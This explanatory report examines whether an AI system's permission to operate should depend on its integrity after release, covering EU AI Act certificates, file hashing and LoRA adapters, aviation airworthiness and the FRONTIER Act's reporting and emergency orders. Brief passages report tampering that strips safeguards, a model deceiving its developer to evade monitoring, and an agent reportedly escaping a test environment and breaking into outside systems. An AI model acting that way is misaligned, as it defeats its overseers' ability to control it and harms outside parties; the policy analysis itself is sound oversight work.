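# Making an AI system's permission to operate depend on its integrity after release

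## What permission and integrity mean for an AI system

Developers test an AI system before they release it, and for some uses the law requires an outside body to check it too. The decision to let the system operate rests on evidence about one version at one time. After release, customers retrain the system, attackers alter it, its provider updates it, and researchers find faults that the tests missed. Regulators and developers therefore have to decide whether the system's permission to keep operating should depend on it staying in the condition in which it was approved.

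### Models, systems and weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large sets of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and suitable software can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for example to teach it to read radiology reports or refuse dangerous requests.

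A model is only part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Laws often leave the boundary vague. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and proposes a workable distinction. The model is the trained numbers plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them, and the system is everything else needed to take in inputs and deliver outputs. Under this definition, the provider's standing instructions to the model and any database it consults belong only to the system. An adapter, a small file of extra trained numbers attached to a finished model,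 belongs to the model.

Who holds the weights matters even more for permission. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, on servers its provider chooses. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the leading proprietary models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A provider can fix a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it or recall copies already downloaded. Some providers let customers alter hosted models through paid fine-tuning services, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a hosted model's protections that way. The provider can at least prevent further changes of this kind by closing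 its fine-tuning service.

### Forms of permission and who can withdraw them

Permission here means whatever lets a system operate, and the most direct form is a government licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a proposal for licences that a developer would keep only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment, including continued testing of the released model. The agency that issued a licence could revoke it. The paper leaves open whether that agency should be the US Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new body.

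The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. For some systems, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, carries out the check and issues a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The provider can appeal. Certificates expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and extending one requires a re-assessment. For many high-risk uses, the Act lets providers assess their own systems. These systems have no certificate to withdraw, so national market surveillance authorities have to order a failing system off the market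 instead.

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The authority that grants the licence, usually the Commerce Department in the United States, can revoke it. Revocation stops further transfers but does not recover files that have already been sent.

Developers also grant permission when they decide to release a model. A company that hosts its model can reverse that decision by switching off access. Customers accept terms of service, and many open-weight models come with a copyright licence, which is a private agreement unrelated to a regulator's licence. The developer can end such an agreement when a user breaks it, and platforms such as Hugging Face can take down models that violate their terms. These steps remove a user's right to the model or a convenient place to download it, but they don't disable a copy on someone's own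 computer.

Regulators can also stop a system that never needed approval. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model. The authority imposed its remedy on the system, although its complaint was at least partly about the model.

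### Three kinds of integrity

A system has identity integrity when its running files match, bit for bit, the files that someone approved. Anyone who can inspect the files can check this and get a yes-or-no answer.

A system has maintenance integrity when its operator has patched known faults and its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use or behaviour) are up to date. It can lose this integrity when someone discovers a new fault, even if its files have not changed.

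Behavioural integrity means that the system still acts within the limits on which its approval was based, such as an error rate or a category of request that it must refuse. Some of these limits will come from the EU Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy that users can expect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that, after an amendment this year, this duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

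Behavioural integrity has to allow for some variation in a system's outputs. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ran an unchanged model twice, varying only how the computer grouped the requests for processing. The resulting tiny numerical differences changed the substance of 11–21% of its answers in open-ended chat. A regulator who required the same answer every time would fail a system that nobody had modified, so whoever sets the standard has to choose how much variation to tolerate.

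### How a system changes after release

Downstream fine-tuning is the most ordinary change. A customer or another developer trains the model further for their own purpose, usually a legitimate one. Fine-tuning is one of many ways to adapt a trained model, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 of them. Some change the model's weights, while others leave the stored weights as they are and give the model new documents or instructions, or adjust its intermediate calculations while it runs. This variety is a problem for rules that measure a change by the computing power it took. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use a threshold of one third of the computation that went into the original training, but knowledge editing, which rewrites selected facts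 inside a model, can alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

Tampering with weights often uses the same techniques as fine-tuning, but the person doing it lacks authority and aims to remove safeguards or plant unwanted behaviour. If a model's weights are open, an attacker does not need to break in to get them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluators judge an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as by its behaviour at release.

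Providers sometimes change hosted systems without telling users, which is called a silent update. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how updates affect people who rely on a system. For example, a doctor learns over months when to trust a diagnostic tool. After an update, the same scan may produce a different result, and the doctor has no way to tell why. Even if the new version is more accurate on average, it may be more dangerous when used by a doctor who learned when to trust the old one.

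In the remaining case, the system itself does not change. Either researchers find a weakness that was already there at approval, or the world changes and the training data no longer match it. Engineers call the second problem drift. For example, a symptom checker trained on data from before a new disease appeared will misjudge patients who have it, even though the model's weights are the same.

| Change | Who makes it | Do the approved files stay the same? | Effect on behaviour |
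|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream fine-tuning | A customer or another developer | No if training overwrites the weights; yes if it adds a separate adapter | Intended in one area, often wider |
| Tampering with weights | An attacker, or a user who wants the safeguards gone | No | Safeguards weaken or disappear |
| Provider update | The provider | No | Often better overall, and different in ways users may not expect |
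| Newly found weakness or drift | Nobody | Yes | The flaw was there all along, or the same model now meets unfamiliar cases |

### A worked example with a file hash

The usual way to check identity integrity is with a hash. A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal. The same file always gives the same string, while a file that differs by a single bit gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it impractical to construct a second file with a matching string. An inspector can therefore compare two large files by comparing their strings.

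Suppose a hospital buys a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The approval record lists two hashes, one for the model's weights file and one for the whole package of weights, filters and serving software. After approval, a researcher finds a flaw in the serving software that lets an outsider switch off the filters, and the provider patches it. The patch changes the package hash but not the weights hash. An inspector who goes by the package hash has to report the system as unapproved, even though the patch made it safer.

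In May the hospital trains an adapter on its own messages to teach the system local abbreviations. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original table of weights *W* and computes with *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables of new numbers. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An eight-column *B* and an eight-row *A* together hold 65,536 numbers, roughly 0.4% as many. The adapter is stored in a separate file from the base weights, which still give 7c1e. The system may now rank an urgent message as routine, but an inspector who checks only the base weights will find no change.

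A file this small can change a model's behavior outside the area the customer intended. Usama and Qadir trained LoRA updates for narrow purposes and counted which decisions changed, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were in the area the update was meant to affect. A medical update to one model in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family changed 9.9% of its decisions on non-medical questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so a regulator watching only the average would have seen a slight improvement and missed how many decisions had changed.

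The inspector could also hash the adapter, the standing instructions and the database. Each addition closes a gap but means that more routine changes will break the match. A hospital that updates its list of clinics every morning would be running an unapproved system after the first update. Even a hash of everything would still have matched on the day before the March flaw was discovered, when the filters were already open to attack. An unchanged hash is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but it is useful because it establishes which files the test evidence describes. Cryptographic attestation tries to solve the separate problem of proving that a distant machine is running those files.

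### When "unmodified" and "patched" conflict

A rule that requires a system to be both unmodified and fully patched becomes impossible to obey as soon as someone finds a fault. Once the operator installs the fix, the files no longer match the approved version, but waiting leaves a known fault in place.

Buyers of encryption products have long had to choose between a validated version and a patched one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validates cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, for use by federal agencies. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*, when a module receives a security patch, the old version remains validated but the patched one is not, because nobody has tested the new code. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) page adds that the institute regards unvalidated cryptography as no protection,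 so data encrypted with the patched module officially counted as plain text. Vendors pressed for a change. Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) describes two years of joint work that ended in May 2018 with a faster revalidation route for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities. Patched modules still had to be revalidated under the new route.

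Another option is to authorise changes in advance. Under the EU Act, a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, but retraining that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not count as one. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for its future modifications. Changes that follow the plan and meet its acceptance criteria need no new submission.

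Published proposals already disagree about how much an AI system may change without a new review. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for makers of medical AI, would treat any modification as a new iteration of the model that the team must validate again. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI in US government agencies, warns that requiring full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, and reserves it for changes that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. A freeze also creates safety risks, because a system that nobody may update becomes steadily less suited to the conditions it works in.

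Advance authorisation helps only if the change stays within its declared bounds, and the results for LoRA updates suggest that it often will not. In the same experiments, Usama and Qadir reduced unintended changes three- to sevenfold for several kinds of update by also training the updated model to reproduce the old model's decisions on other prompts. For multiple-choice decisions, they could then certify, from a few hundred to a few thousand samples, that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed. No update passed in open-ended chat, so there is still no test that could confirm that a change to a chatbot stayed within its authorised bounds.

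### Three positions

The first position is that permission should end when a system's safeguards fail, and return only once someone has shown that they work again. The second is that permission should continue through ordinary updates, with a new review only for significant changes. The third is that permission should not apply to models at all, and the law should instead regulate the companies that develop them and how people use them. Supporters of these positions disagree about how easily others can undo a model's safeguards, and whether anyone can detect a change or prove that none has happened. They also disagree about which failures justify withdrawing permission, and who should answer for a system that several parties have handled.

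## The case for permission that ends when safeguards fail

Supporters of continuing authorisation point out that a safety test covers one version of a system on one date. If the provider retrains the model, the test results describe a version that no longer runs. If an attacker finds a way past the filters, the test overstated how safe the system was. A regulator who lets the approval stand is assuming that the new version behaves like the old one, or that the new weakness doesn't matter. Sometimes that is true, but the side effects of Usama and Qadir's narrow updates show that the assumption is risky. Supporters want the operator to show that the assumption is correct, because the operator made the change, has the usage records and earns the revenue.

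Ending permission when safeguards fail also gives developers a stronger incentive to maintain them. A developer whose permission outlasts its safeguards has a strong reason to pass the test but a weaker one to keep checking afterwards. Losing permission would cost the developer money each day the safeguards stayed broken, so it would have reason to build protections that engineers can repair quickly. It would also have reason to think hard before publishing weights, since nobody can repair the downloaded copies.

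A workable rule has to name the safeguards on which permission depends and specify how the operator proves that they work. It also has to let an operator who has fixed the fault regain permission. It doesn't have to end permission after every change, and doing so would recreate the conflict between keeping a system unmodified and patching it.

### Licensing proposals, 2023 and 2026

An early version of the idea appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which considered a government licence for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under the deployment licence, a developer would have to demonstrate compliance with a set of safety standards to get a regulator's permission and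 to keep it. The paper also discussed a licence for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first.

To keep a licence under the suggested standards, developers would repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and again before any large update. If the model moved into a different risk category, they would promptly change the restrictions on its use. They would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice, which could mean holding back the weights until release seemed safe enough. A model with no discovered severe risks but notable uncertainty might face extra monitoring and restrictions for a period such as 12 months, which would then be lifted if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared.

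Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that it could overburden developers of the systems that existed in 2023. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 97% agreed that leading laboratories should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. This is strong support for monitoring, but the experts were asked what laboratories should do, and someone can favour monitoring without wanting the law to withdraw permission.

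Three years later, Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, that catastrophic harm is still theoretical but the capabilities that could cause it, especially in hacking, already exist. American developers submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, and can stop at any time. Sexton calls deeming a model safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact," and wants mandatory review before release and evaluations that continue after it. Sexton also wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible.

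Sexton describes the requirements for release in much more detail than what happens afterwards. The memo endorses continuous oversight but doesn't specify which failure would end a released model's permission or how its developer could regain it, two questions that aviation regulators have already had to work out.

### How an aircraft keeps its certificate

Under US aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design, then a separate airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that matches the design and is in a condition for safe operation. Under section 21.181 of the federal aviation regulations, a standard airworthiness certificate has no fixed expiry date. It stays effective as long as the aircraft remains on the US register and its maintenance and alterations follow the regulations.

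Several procedures support that condition. Most small private aircraft need an inspection every 12 months, and a qualified mechanic, usually in private business, can do it and return the aircraft to service. A company that wants to make a major change to another company's design must obtain a supplemental type certificate. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive with a remedy and a deadline. The deadline can be as soon as the next flight or many flying hours away. After it passes, each flight without the remedy is a separate violation. An owner can still apply for a special permit to fly the aircraft to a repair base if it can make that trip safely.

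This arrangement largely avoids the choice between a validated version and a patched one. Once a directive takes effect, an aircraft complies only if it has been repaired. Maintenance is a condition of the permission, so owners don't lose the certificate by carrying it out according to the rules.

The comparison with aircraft works best for hosted models. The provider is known and controls the servers, and a way past the filters that works for one customer will often work for others. A regulator could publish the fault, what the fix must achieve, and a deadline based on how much harm the fault allows. The deadline matters because misuse of deployed models is hard to prevent, which Anderljung and colleagues count among the basic problems of the field. If every successful bypass ended permission at once, few chatbots would stay in service for long. In one respect, hosted models are easier to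 maintain than aircraft, since the provider can repair a single service instead of thousands of machines.

The comparison with aircraft mostly fails for open-weight models. The FAA keeps a register of aircraft, but nobody has a list of the copies of a downloaded weights file, and anyone with a copy can ignore a directive with little risk of being caught.

Measurement is a problem for both kinds of model. A mechanic can measure a crack and compare it with a limit, but a chatbot inspector has no comparable limit to apply, as Usama and Qadir's failed certifications showed. Metal fatigue also develops at rates that engineers can estimate, whereas chatbot safeguards fail because attackers search for weaknesses that the last repair left open.

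Aviation also shows that a regulator with the power to withdraw permission may not use it soon enough. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA could have grounded the model but judged that a smaller remedy would do. It ordered airlines to revise the flight manual and left the model in service. A second crash in March 2019 brought the deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the model three days later and kept it grounded until November 2020, when it required new flight-control software before any return to service. The flaw had been in the certified design from the start.

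### The FRONTIER Act and its status

Parts of this approach appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

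Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. LegiScan, a legislative tracking service, lists no action in its *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in the next Congress. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that Democrats will then hold both chambers.

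Every developer of a covered model has some duties, and larger companies have more. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

### What a modification would trigger

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are releasing weights, enabling a new fine-tuning capability and adding a feature. The developer can deploy a model with such a change without anyone's approval, but before or when it does, it must publish a transparency report that describes the change, the risk assessments and their results.

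The definition covers two decisions that matter a great deal for safety, because both enable other people to alter the model. It covers changes to the model itself less well. A provider that quietly retrains a hosted model without changing the service could argue that its deployment has not changed, unless the retrained version counts as a new model. The definition is also partly circular, because a change qualifies only if it requires a risk assessment, and the developer will often be the first to decide whether it does. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write clearer criteria.

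The bill covers tampering under its incident reporting rules. If someone steals a model's weights, or accesses or modifies them without authorisation, the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The sponsors' summary, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, omits modification, but the bill's text includes it.

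Other reportable incidents are actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the term would probably cover the event that one co-sponsor cited at the bill's introduction. In that event, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment that month and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

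This list does not include the failure of a safeguard. If researchers found a reliable way past a model's filters and nobody had yet used it to cause catastrophic harm, the developer would not have to report it as an incident. The bill's drafters had considered such failures, because the clause that overrides state law bars states from imposing new reporting duties on developers for subjects that include "material failure of a safety mitigation." For anyone who wants permission to depend on working safeguards, this is the most serious gap in the bill.

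One provision does look like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year and whenever the listed information changes materially or a model changes owners. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not whether its models are safe. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

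The outside assessments come closer to continuing authorisation. Very large developers must hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private auditor, to judge whether their safety practices keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The auditor must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model mean that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer then has a week to respond, and the auditor has another week to judge whether the response is adequate. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the auditor's report. The Under Secretary can also order an assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a substantial modification.

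So an auditor can formally declare that a test result has expired, and the model still keeps its permission. The developer has to answer the auditor's recommendations, but no clause expressly obliges it to carry them out. **Under this bill a modification triggers disclosure and possibly an assessment. It does not end permission automatically.**

| Event | What the bill requires | Does permission end? |
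|---|---|---|
| Developer deploys a substantially modified model | A public report before or at deployment | No |
| Someone alters or steals weights without authority | A report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | No |
| A large developer's disclosure statement lapses | Renewal and a fee | Yes, for all its frontier models, with a fine of $10,000 a day |
| An auditor finds that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | An out-of-cycle report and a response from the developer | No |
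| The Secretary of Commerce determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency order, if the Secretary chooses to issue one | Yes, wholly or in part, for a limited time |

### How the emergency orders would work

Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for safety reasons, and only after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A hospital's AI system that starts to misjudge urgent messages would almost certainly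 not meet this test.

For the models the bill does cover, the test for an "imminent catastrophic risk" is looser than its name suggests. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, that definition requires the Secretary to find that a foreseeable danger exists now, but not that a disaster is close.

An order can cover all uses of a model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary can also make a restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are present. For example, an order could stop a company from offering a model to the public unless a particular filter for biological weapons requests is running, while vetted laboratories keep their access. This power is the only part of the bill that can make permission to operate a model depend directly on the state of its safeguards, and the Secretary can use it only after determining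 that there is an emergency.

The process has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the chance to fix it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, or until seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary cannot issue another for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

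To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal for up to 90 more requires a fresh finding on current facts. Without a renewal, the provisional and final orders together could last about 135 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can apply for rescission and receive an answer within 14 days.

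Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order exists, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., then has exclusive jurisdiction and can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Filing a case does not suspend the order. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who violates an order wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

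Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to models that anyone makes by altering the suspended model's weights, including by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A developer could not escape a suspension by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

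An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone with actual notice who acts in concert with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who downloaded the weights last year and fine-tunes them alone would not obviously be bound, even though the order covers the resulting model. The bill therefore gives strong protection against a company that tries to evade an order, but little control over copies that have already spread.

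Supporters of continuing authorisation want the operator to have to show that it still meets the conditions for operating. Aviation already works this way. An aircraft owner who cannot show that the annual inspection took place may not fly, and the FAA does not have to prove that the aircraft is dangerous. The bill's procedures instead put the burden on the government, because a frontier model keeps operating until the government shows that it is dangerous.

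### The objection from delay

Sexton concedes that regulators may be too slow. Developers release frontier models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Anderljung and colleagues add that premature rules could lock in immature tests, burden AI safety research and strengthen the leading companies.

This objection is strongest against approval before release. Under continuing authorisation, a working system stays in service during a routine review and has to stop only if its safeguards have failed or the operator misses a deadline. Updates are harder because a new version may have to wait while the old one gets worse. Repairs should therefore take priority. An operator could install a security fix immediately and submit the evidence afterwards, which would avoid the problem NIST created for users of patched encryption modules. Private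 inspectors can also do some of the agency's work, as mechanics do in aviation.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the delay because it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Sexton criticises it for this omission. A competing Senate proposal, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would set up tests before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press.

Supporters have not answered the part of the objection about capacity. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Under the House bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for private auditors, and developers would have a year after the first licence was issued to hire an auditor, so the first assessment might come 18 months or more after enactment. If a regulator cannot re-examine a repaired system promptly, a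 temporary loss of permission becomes a long one, and operators will have a reason to hide faults.

### The objection from political misuse

A government that can withdraw permission can also use that power to punish a company. Sexton warns that a president could use control over releases for reasons unrelated to safety, and points to the export-control directive that suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

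The House bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground in any other way would be unenforceable. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. These constraints make the procedure considerably better than improvised restrictions.

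They still leave room for abuse. The Secretary issues the order and then either decides the developer's challenge to it or picks the officer who runs the hearing. Since no court can normally intervene during the provisional stage, a company could lose up to 45 days of sales even if the case against it was weak. The exclusivity clause also wouldn't cover an official who restricted a model on some other ground, such as foreign policy, unless a court found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

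Giving the decision to private auditors would move it further from the White House, but the developers pay the auditors. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It also makes auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury, so an auditor who is merely careless risks only its licence.

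Setting the conditions in advance would protect better against favouritism. Any aircraft owner who misses an inspection must stop flying, and no official has to single that owner out. A licence for AI systems could likewise set the same terms for every developer, listing the safeguards to be tested, the results that count as failure and the time allowed for repair. Officials could still enforce the terms selectively, but outsiders could see when two models failed the same test and only one lost its permission. However, developers will learn to pass the listed tests, and the regulator will still need some discretion for failures that nobody thought to list.

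## The case for reviewing only significant changes

Most changes to an AI system don't make it more dangerous. Providers fix crashes, add new clinics to a list, reword the text on a button and close security holes, sometimes several times a week. Supporters of review thresholds want permission to continue through changes like these, and want regulators to review a system again only when a change is large enough to cast doubt on the original approval.

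The best argument for reviewing only significant changes is that reviewing every change delays updates. Suppose a provider finishes one update a week and an assessor needs six weeks to review each one. Users would always run a version at least six weeks old, and attackers would have six more weeks to exploit each security hole after its patch was finished. A regulator could let patches skip the wait, but someone would then have to decide which updates count as patches, so the rule would still need a threshold.

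Assessors are also scarce. The European Union has struggled to prepare even for first assessments of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the rules for these systems in July 2026, cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements. Assessment bodies that cannot yet handle new products could not also re-approve every weekly update. If they had to try, reviewers would probably approve most updates with little scrutiny, including the occasional one that mattered.

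Cost also favors reviewing only significant changes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing some systems into line with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. A provider that had to pay even a small part of that for each update would release fewer updates, and might first drop safety improvements that customers never notice.

These arguments show that a regulator needs some threshold, but not where it should be. Existing laws set very different thresholds.

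### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The Act's definition of a substantial modification applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Those requirements include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight.

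A substantially modified system legally counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and has to arrange the assessment. But according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect.

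CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Other cases are much less clear. The department might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different demographic groups. Or it might lower the shortlist cut-off using a setting the vendor provides, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data.

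The definition depends on a change's effects, so a one-line edit to a filter can count as significant if it makes the system less robust. CERRE suggests that official guidance should explicitly cover changes to safeguards, including replaced filters and altered safety thresholds. The drawback of this definition is that a provider may have to test the modified system thoroughly to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

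The definition also applies only when a system has been changed. Discovering a weakness does not change the system, so it does not trigger a new assessment, however badly the safeguards have failed. In such cases, the Act relies on separate duties to monitor released systems and correct faults.

### When the EU rules apply

None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

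Systems already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules until their designs change significantly. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change. But the rules will apply to a recruitment system sold to private companies in November 2027 only if its design later changes significantly.

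Providers still have little official guidance on where that threshold lies. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but CERRE reported in June 2026 that these were still in preparation. The July amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on overlaps with product safety law, but set none for the guidelines on substantial modification.

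CERRE wants the guidelines to keep routine updates outside the regime, so that providers don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that included the paper, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold for new assessments. But CERRE also asks the Commission to consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, and concedes that this would raise providers' costs.

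### Changes approved in advance

The Act's exemption for planned changes covers systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. A system that adjusts to user feedback can therefore drift only within the limits that the provider assessed. Providers must choose between a broad initial assessment, which costs more at the start, and a narrow one, which may not cover later updates.

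The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into medical device law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol gives the data, retraining method, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and explains how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
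- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

Suppose the FDA authorises software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, along with a plan for retraining it on images from new makes of scanner. The plan might require each retrained version to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms than before. If a version meets both requirements, the manufacturer can release it without another submission, but the plan does not allow the release of a version that finds only 93%.

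A plan must keep a device within its intended use, so it could not cover teaching the same software to detect tumours. Changes that the plan does not cover fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer usually also needs a new submission to rewrite the plan. The FDA can require a plan to include notification if the device stops working as intended.

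Approving a plan for future changes is the best existing answer to the conflict between keeping a system unmodified and keeping it patched, because the approval covers a range of versions and the regulator has already agreed how to test each one. It works well for a device with one task and a measurable error rate. But the provider of a general-purpose chatbot could not list all the ways retraining might change its behaviour or, judging by Usama and Qadir's results, confirm that a change had stayed within the plan.

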